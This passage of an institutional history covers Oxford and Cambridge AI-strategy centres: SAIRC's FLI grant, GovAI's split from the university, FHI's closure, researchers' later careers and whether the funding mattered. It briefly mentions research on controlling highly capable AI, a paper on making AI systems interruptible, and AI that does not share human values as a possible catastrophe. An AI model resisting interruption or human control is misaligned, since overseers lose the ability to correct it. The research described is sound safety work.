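| How can engineers control a very capable system? | A chapter on AI safety | The question is what safety requires of institutions |
| Which policies work best? | Regulation, institutions and mechanisms | Researchers should ask the question, with no tested answers yet |

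The two biggest losses, shown in the last two rows, were in technical research and the testing of regulation. Dafoe's programme left technical research, one of SAIRC's two lines of work, to others, although FHI kept a separate AI safety group. The applicants had promised to test regulation in advance, but this became a list of questions to answer first.

Dafoe also widened the subject from systems that exceed human abilities in most fields, the focus of the 2015 summary, to "transformative AI", meaning any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He did so because such AI might not look revolutionary to most people at first, just as the first steam engines would not have. This brought in unemployment, inequality and trade policy.

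The applicants had named two sources of danger, bad actors and the technology itself. Dafoe listed four possible catastrophes: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI that does not share human values, and a slow loss of values through competition. In the last, everyone survives, but each country or company has to keep giving up things it cares about to match its rivals. Bostrom's scenario of digital workers who earn only their running costs is an example.

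Some of FLI's original criteria also survived. In 2015 FLI had asked its center applicants to consider whether a policy could adapt over time. Dafoe's slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) described good governance as effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

In a SAIRC paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued for an early promise to share the gains from superintelligence, which led to a specific proposal. *The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Flynn, Dafoe and others, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. GovAI listed the paper in its 2020 annual report.

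A company might agree because it would be unlikely to have to pay. Suppose, as an invented example, that it promises 20 percent of any annual profit above $1 trillion and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion. It would owe $200 billion if it earned that much, but the promise's expected cost is $200 million. However, a company rich enough to owe the money may also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

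### Why GovAI left the university

The programme was changing its name in August 2018, when Dafoe's agenda had "Centre for the Governance of AI" on its title page but "Governance of AI Program" in its acknowledgements. By January 2019, according to GovAI's *About us*, its researchers had spoken at events involving the European Parliament, the US Congress and the German foreign office.

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both jobs and that GovAI's status as a university research centre depended on his Oxford appointment. GovAI gave this as the reason for becoming an independent non-profit. It also expected to have much less administrative work outside the university, and most of its members already worked elsewhere.

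Sandberg gives a different reason, writing that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" from the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. GovAI's explanation is more specific and was given at the time, whereas Sandberg was writing three years later about a faculty that had just closed his institute. Both could be right, since Dafoe's new job forced a decision and the restrictions probably made it less attractive to find another director and stay.

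Dafoe's move also raised the question of how a DeepMind employee could help to lead GovAI's research on the regulation of AI companies, a subject on its agenda. In an online reply to the announcement, a reader pointed out that DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, stood to gain or lose from such regulation.

GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decision, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, government or universities. It also said it had seldom taken a position in its work on whether there should be more or less regulation. It later said it did not accept money from private companies. These rules cover money and individual decisions, but do less about the choice of research topics, where a founder's influence is hard to see.

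GovAI relaunched on 28 October 2021, with Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president. GovAI's fuller announcement listed Ord as a member of the advisory board and Brundage and Flynn among the affiliates. The new organisation at first stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI, then in June 2025 opened an office in London and moved there.

GovAI now concentrates on the threats that general-purpose AI systems pose to security, both today and in more extreme forms later. Its researchers ask four main questions:

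- How can developers make responsible decisions about building and releasing their systems?
- How can governments use regulation to make developers and users behave responsibly?
- What can countries achieve together?
- How should governments and companies decide who gets access to computing power?

These questions are closer to SAIRC's application than Dafoe's agenda was, since they are about what governments and companies should do. In 2021 GovAI described most of its work so far as "fairly foundational" and its concrete advice to policymakers as a development of the previous year or two. GovAI's researchers can study systems that companies already sell, whereas the applicants in 2015 wanted to write policy for machines that did not exist.

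GovAI's work on "cooperative AI", the design of AI systems that can cooperate and help people cooperate, led to a philanthropic foundation with $15 million.

### The end of FHI

The Governance of AI Program avoided the fate of its parent, FHI. Open Philanthropy promised FHI £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, but the faculty had little capacity to handle new appointments. Much of the money remained unspent after the hiring freeze. Sandberg recalls that one administrator invented a unit, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

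Senior researchers and many junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a report on the academic philosophy blog Daily Nous, Bostrom was also leaving Oxford.

Nearly everything known about the reasons for FHI's closure comes from FHI's side. In a short statement to Daily Nous, reproduced in the online discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised FHI's contribution but did not explain what had gone wrong. The discussion includes a comparison of FHI to a reef fish that had grown too big for its hole and could only enlarge it by upsetting the neighbours. This comparison puts some of the responsibility on FHI, which had grown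 quickly inside a faculty built for ordinary teaching and research.

The Future of Humanity Institute left a closing statement and a list of its key papers. The list's AI section includes Bostrom's paper on openness, Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption, the malicious-use report, Dafoe's research agenda and Ord's history of the atomic bomb. All except Dafoe's agenda have some documented connection to SAIRC.

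### Did the Leverhulme Centre build on SAIRC?

Kumar's claim that the Leverhulme Centre built on SAIRC's work is hard to accept as an account of the centre's origins. Cambridge announced the Leverhulme grant on 3 December 2015, five days before FHI first advertised SAIRC's fellowships, so there was no SAIRC research for the proposal to build on.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported developing the proposal with CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. Ó hÉigeartaigh traced the plan to the research priorities from FLI's Puerto Rico conference, earlier work by FHI and FLI, and Elon Musk's support. He mentioned SAIRC only as a future partner for a "stand-alone centre". The philosopher Huw Price led the new centre, with the computer scientist Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led the Oxford branch, Murray Shanahan the branch at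 Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the branch at Berkeley.

The two centres also overlapped only briefly. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most of the Leverhulme Centre's ten or so research posts to begin in April 2017, and FHI's last definite use of SAIRC's name was in its update for January to March 2017. The best example of cooperation between them is the February 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI.

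Oxford benefited from the new centre. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom said that the money would let FHI expand its own research significantly. The Leverhulme Centre is best understood as a sibling of SAIRC, with a broader remit, a longer grant and two of the same founders. Its ten years of funding would end around October 2026 if they began in October 2016, when its first executive director was due to start. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to raise longer-term funding on top of this grant, but it is unclear whether the centre has done so.

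### Talk of a race, and games about one

Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme Centre's executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh took up SAIRC's main theme in a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks*. They worried that describing AI development as a race encourages people to cut corners on safety and governance and makes conflict more likely, even if nobody was racing before. They wanted AI researchers to challenge this description and present AI as something countries could develop together for everyone's benefit.

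The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how this could work. If talk of a race made two rival teams more hostile to each other, they would cut their safety work, and in the model's simplest case the chance of disaster could rise from zero to 50 percent. The model doesn't show that such talk makes teams more hostile, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not measure whether it does.

There is some historical evidence that talk of a race can encourage one. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, though the United States was ahead, and American missile production rose steeply after he won. Dafoe cited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in his agenda, but he also treated a race as a real possibility that needed studying, which is hard to do without using the word.

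Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of SAIRC's two leaders, now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the Leverhulme Centre and CSER. Its researchers study how AI might have lasting or extreme effects on society, look for ways to steer those effects, and work with governments and industry to put the ideas into practice. This is much the same task as SAIRC's, but no known document calls the programme a continuation of SAIRC, and both centres that run it are at Cambridge.

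The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme's most distinctive work is on foresight. In September 2019, Shahar Avin of CSER led a design session at FHI for *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and companies developing AI. In a 2024 paper that the programme lists under *Futures and foresight*, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and others drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game. They found that AI races tended to destabilise the game's world and that players needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe.

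Brundage had planned something similar at SAIRC, to see how policies held up across several possible futures. The games come closer to testing policies in advance than anything SAIRC published. They are still weak evidence, because the findings rest on what the organisers noticed, and players may behave differently from ministers who spend real money and answer to voters.

The groups that grew out of the Oxford and Cambridge sides have also worked together since. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote GovAI's 2023 report on open-sourcing powerful models, which returned to Bostrom's question about openness. His programme's list of academic papers also includes a 2023 proposal he wrote with Robert Trager, then at GovAI, and others. They suggested an international body that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, as meeting agreed standards for civilian AI. Members would refuse imports whose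 production had involved AI from uncertified countries. This would give governments a reason to join and punish those that stayed out, which answers FLI's 2015 question about enforcement more directly than anything published under SAIRC's name.

According to Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's Centre for Science and Policy profile, still online in August 2026, the programme is active, and he also co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference and leads projects with researchers in China. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists a Global Politics of AI Project, chaired by Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield. It is easily confused with the group that Flynn and Dafoe started at Yale.

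### Where the people went

Leike stayed at DeepMind until he joined OpenAI in early 2021. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began leading a team there to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, the problem SAIRC had hired him to work on. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month to continue the work.

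Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and then advised on the company's readiness for human-level AI. In 2020 he and Avin, who had co-chaired the 2017 workshop, led another large joint report, on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 to work independently, and in January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In its 2015 call for applications, FLI had suggested verification as one of the criteria for judging policies.

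Flynn had moved to CSET in Washington by 2020. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon, where a group funded largely by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary, and it is unclear what he has done since.

Dafoe has remained at DeepMind, where he was director of frontier safety and governance by 2025. Leung entered the field through his programme and had no known post at SAIRC. She worked at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

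After FHI closed, Bostrom set up a small organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Ord is still in Oxford, where he works at the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. Trager, who used to run GovAI's work on strategic modelling, directs the initiative.

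## Would the work have happened without the grant?

Much of what FLI listed under SAIRC's grant would probably have happened anyway, because Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord already worked at FHI on the long-term risks of AI. The two new research posts are the most likely exception. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

When an institute has several funders, a list of publications is a poor guide to the difference one grant made. Suppose an institute charges a philosopher's paper to grant A, but without that grant would have charged it to grant B and cancelled a workshop that B was paying for. Grant A then made the workshop possible, but its funder will list the paper. Similarly, FLI's list could include papers that FHI's staff would have written anyway, and leave out work elsewhere in the institute that the money made possible.

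According to Sandberg, FHI sometimes had to study less relevant subjects in its early years to pay its bills. From 2013 to 2016 it also worked with Amlin, a reinsurance company, on the dangers of insurers all relying on the same models, a project he says was not a natural fit. Money for AI strategy may have mattered partly because it let FHI's staff avoid such projects.

### What Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017

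The fullest assessment of the competition is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published a year and a half after the projects began. Open Philanthropy judged many of the 37 projects in groups. One group was people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the best ways of doing good.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
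|---|---|---|
| Most likely to help the field grow | 4 | Particularly beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the competition; it might have funded them itself |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened anyway; it would probably not have funded them itself |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway |
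| A rationality training centre and its summer school | 2 | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both |

These groups add up to 29 projects and may overlap. Open Philanthropy stressed that it had not evaluated the projects in depth and had low confidence in its judgements. It also didn't name most of them, to avoid unfairly damaging anyone's reputation.

Applying this to SAIRC is therefore an inference. The centre almost certainly belongs among the policy and strategy projects, because FLI reserved its center grants for AI policy. It could also belong to the effective altruism group, since Open Philanthropy described FHI that spring as having a strong focus on the movement. For both groups, Open Philanthropy thought some similar work would have gone ahead anyway. But "at least some" of six projects may not include SAIRC.

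Open Philanthropy's doubt about funding the policy projects directly is harder to apply to the centre, because a month earlier it had recommended £1,620,452 for FHI, a grant explained in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). It may have had other policy projects in mind, or it may have valued the institute more than this project. Its main reason for supporting FHI was Bostrom, and it considered *Superintelligence* the institute's most significant output. It also noted that FHI had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy", which is a serious weakness in the host of a policy centre.

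Open Philanthropy's figures help show whether SAIRC depended on the extra $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy gave FLI. It estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding before it contributed, and many of those cost only about $60,000 a year. SAIRC's $1.5 million was more than Open Philanthropy's whole contribution, so the centre was very probably not one of the eight. Musk's gift mattered most to SAIRC, though FLI might have given the centre less without the extra money, because Open Philanthropy thought that FLI could have saved some of the weaker proposals by cutting other grants.

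Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about applicants who presented their existing research as AI safety and then carried on as before. FHI had studied the risks of advanced AI for years, so that worry doesn't apply to SAIRC. The doubt is whether other funders would have paid for the same research.

### The evidence for a larger effect

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a more favourable view of its programme. Its *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report* counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended, across all 37 projects. FLI credited only two of the papers to Bostrom's grant, about one in twenty, although the centre received more than a fifth of the money.

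The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAIRC because its fellows arrived in mid-2016 and the workshop on malicious uses of AI took place the following February. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their importance. The "peer-reviewed" total seems too high, because FLI's list includes working papers and technical reports, such as the first version of Bostrom's paper on openness. No count of publications shows which ones depended on the grant.

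Supporters can also point to the later careers of Leike and Brundage, since few programmes of this size have had two early appointees become so prominent.

A broader argument is that a centre at Oxford and Cambridge made the subject respectable. Open Philanthropy listed greater legitimacy for AI safety research among the benefits of the competition, but did not know how large this benefit was. FLI claimed that the paper on interruption had helped bring concerns about controlling AI into the mainstream, because DeepMind had co-written it and newspapers had covered it. Sandberg adds that FHI's researchers responded to sceptics by publishing regularly at AI conferences, which helped make technical safety research credible.

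All three had a stake in the programme's success, and there were other causes. FHI had been at Oxford for a decade when the centre opened, and *Superintelligence* and FLI's open letter had already drawn wide attention. Open Philanthropy reports that an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of that letter, but it was unsure whether the grants competition had also played a part. SAIRC probably made the subject more respectable, but most of the change had other causes.

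### How the sums compare

FLI's grant reached FHI as FHI's two largest sources of income were ending. According to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School provided 60 percent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, and Amlin 20 percent. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates the end of the school's funding to 2015, and the work with Amlin finished in 2016.

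But FHI also had new money from other sources. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced the European Research Council's €2 million grant to Bostrom on 25 August 2015, eight weeks after FLI's announcement. Open Philanthropy gave FHI general support in March 2017 and promised far more in July 2018, with part of the money depending on successful hiring, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018).

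| Money | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIRC | About £1 million | Up to 3 years | £333,000, for Oxford and Cambridge together |
| European Research Council | €2 million | Normally up to 5 years | €400,000 over 5 years |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.62 million | Not stated | £1 million of it went into reserves |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | Up to £13.43 million | 3 years | Up to £4.5 million |
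| Leverhulme Centre | £10 million | 10 years | £1 million, for four universities |

FHI's revenue was about £1 million a year in early 2017. The SAIRC grant provided about a third of that if Oxford kept all of it. Open Philanthropy's 2018 awards were worth up to 13 times as much a year as the SAIRC grant, which therefore mattered most in the two years before they arrived.

The pound fell sharply in 2016, so the comparison is less exact. If FLI's donors paid in dollars, a yearly instalment of $500,000 was worth about £406,000 at the exchange rate of Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant.

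Sandberg writes in his history that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in FLI's 2015 round. The awards to Bostrom, Evans and Cotton-Barratt add up to $1.85 million, so he must have counted the joint centre's money as FHI's. Oxford may have kept nearly all of that money, leaving little for Cambridge, or he may have used the amounts that FLI announced.

### The openness paper

There is little reason to think Bostrom's paper on openness depended on the grant. Bostrom had co-written the race model before FLI existed, and openness became topical because of the launch of OpenAI, which had nothing to do with SAIRC.

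Bostrom also had money for the subject from the European Research Council, which the journal version credits. The summary of the council's project in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists "machine intelligence" as a possible source of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy wrote in March 2017 that Bostrom's own work was "already funded". But it also listed FLI among FHI's funders at the time, so that funding may have included SAIRC's grant.

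At most, FLI's grant may have let him write the paper sooner. Much the same is true of Armstrong's work on interruption. Another donor already supported him, and Sandberg traces his interest in making AI systems indifferent to certain events back to a report from 2010.

### The two posts

The evidence is much stronger for the posts that Leike and Brundage filled. Both posts were part of SAIRC from the start, and FHI had little spare money to create them. Before Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, FHI's unrestricted reserves were only about £327,000, roughly four months of spending. Open Philanthropy expected larger reserves to let FHI make job offers without waiting for the results of grant applications. So in 2015 FHI probably needed a specific grant for each new post.

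Without FLI, the European grant would still have paid for one researcher to study decisions about existential risk. FHI could also have created similar posts after March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it about £620,000 for junior staff. SAIRC's grant therefore most likely created two posts about a year earlier than FHI could otherwise have managed.

The grant's effect on the careers of Leike and Brundage is less certain. Leike already had his doctorate and soon left for DeepMind, so he would probably have had a similar career without Oxford. The grant probably made more difference to Brundage, because his post led to the workshop and report on malicious uses of AI before he went to OpenAI.

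The report is therefore the publication most likely to have depended on SAIRC's money. Someone else could have organised it, since Avin at CSER saw the same gap in the research, but the grant put a researcher in Oxford whose job included that subject.

FLI's yearly renewals made its grants less useful. Some grantees told Open Philanthropy that receiving a three-year award as separate one-year grants made it harder to plan hires and get their universities to approve them. By contrast, Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the Leverhulme Centre's ten years of funding as a step towards giving talented people lasting careers in the field.

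### The governance group

SAIRC helped prepare FHI's Governance of AI Program, but another funder paid for at least part of it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that its earlier grants had "helped fund part of" the programme. It presumably meant its general support grant of March 2017, because the only other grant it mentioned was for biosecurity.

The programme needed people as well as money. Flynn had been working with Dafoe since 2016 on the research group at Yale, a project that FLI listed under the grant. If SAIRC's money paid for part of Flynn's time, it gave the programme about a year of preparation. Dafoe's Yale salary and FHI's general funds could also have covered this work, and there is no public record of who paid for what.

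Open Philanthropy would probably have supported this kind of work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) without SAIRC. It knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI, and FHI named AI strategy as one of four themes that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant would support. The SAIRC grant's direct effect on the programme was therefore probably modest.

SAIRC may have helped indirectly to win Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI, which helped to pay for the programme that replaced SAIRC. One of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant was FHI's collaboration with DeepMind, which had produced Orseau and Armstrong's paper. Open Philanthropy was also pleased that some of FHI's recent hires had backgrounds in machine learning, and SAIRC had advertised for a machine learning researcher. Leike had left before the grant, though, so Open Philanthropy may have been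 thinking of other people.

### A small network of funders

The grant's effect is harder to judge because the people who judged it often belonged to the same small circle as the people who received it. Dewey, who had helped to run the competition while at FHI, is the clearest example. By April 2017 he was the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for AI, and many of the judgements in its assessment were his. Beckstead, who had also worked at FHI, investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 and 2018 grants to FHI and a $250,000 grant it made to FLI.

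The donors overlapped too. Alexander Tamas paid for Armstrong's post at FHI and gave money to FLI. Jaan Tallinn co-founded FLI and CSER. GiveWell disclosed that the head of MIRI, which submitted two proposals to the competition, shared a house with two of GiveWell's analysts.

The criticism is that a few funders and institutes who already agreed with one another decided which questions the new field would study. Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, both SAIRC host institutes, made a version of this criticism in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk rested on a narrow set of moral assumptions and needed more diverse views. When they published the paper, they reported that some senior colleagues had urged them not to, for fear of losing grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy.

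FLI's awards partly support the critics. By Open Philanthropy's count, only eight of the 37 grants went to the effective altruism community, which suggests a fairly open competition. It looks less open by value, because FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, more than a quarter of the total.

The funders' defence is that they disclosed their ties, used outside reviewers and were willing to criticise their friends. Open Philanthropy did write that FHI's junior researchers lacked guidance and that the institute's expertise in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, but it still gave the grant. Some ties were unavoidable in such a small field.

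A better reply is that funders outside the effective altruism community reached similar conclusions. Within six months of FLI's award, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust had both backed research that Bostrom helped lead. Both chose what to fund through their own procedures.

This reply became weaker after 2017. FHI welcomed Open Philanthropy's general support because it would make the institute less dependent on large academic grants, which restricted whom it could hire. Sandberg praises the freedom that came from a funder "aligned with FHI's mission" and calls Open Philanthropy the institute's most important funder. The support relieved FHI of chasing unsuitable grants, but it also gave one foundation, whose staff included former colleagues, more influence over the institute's future than any academic funder had.
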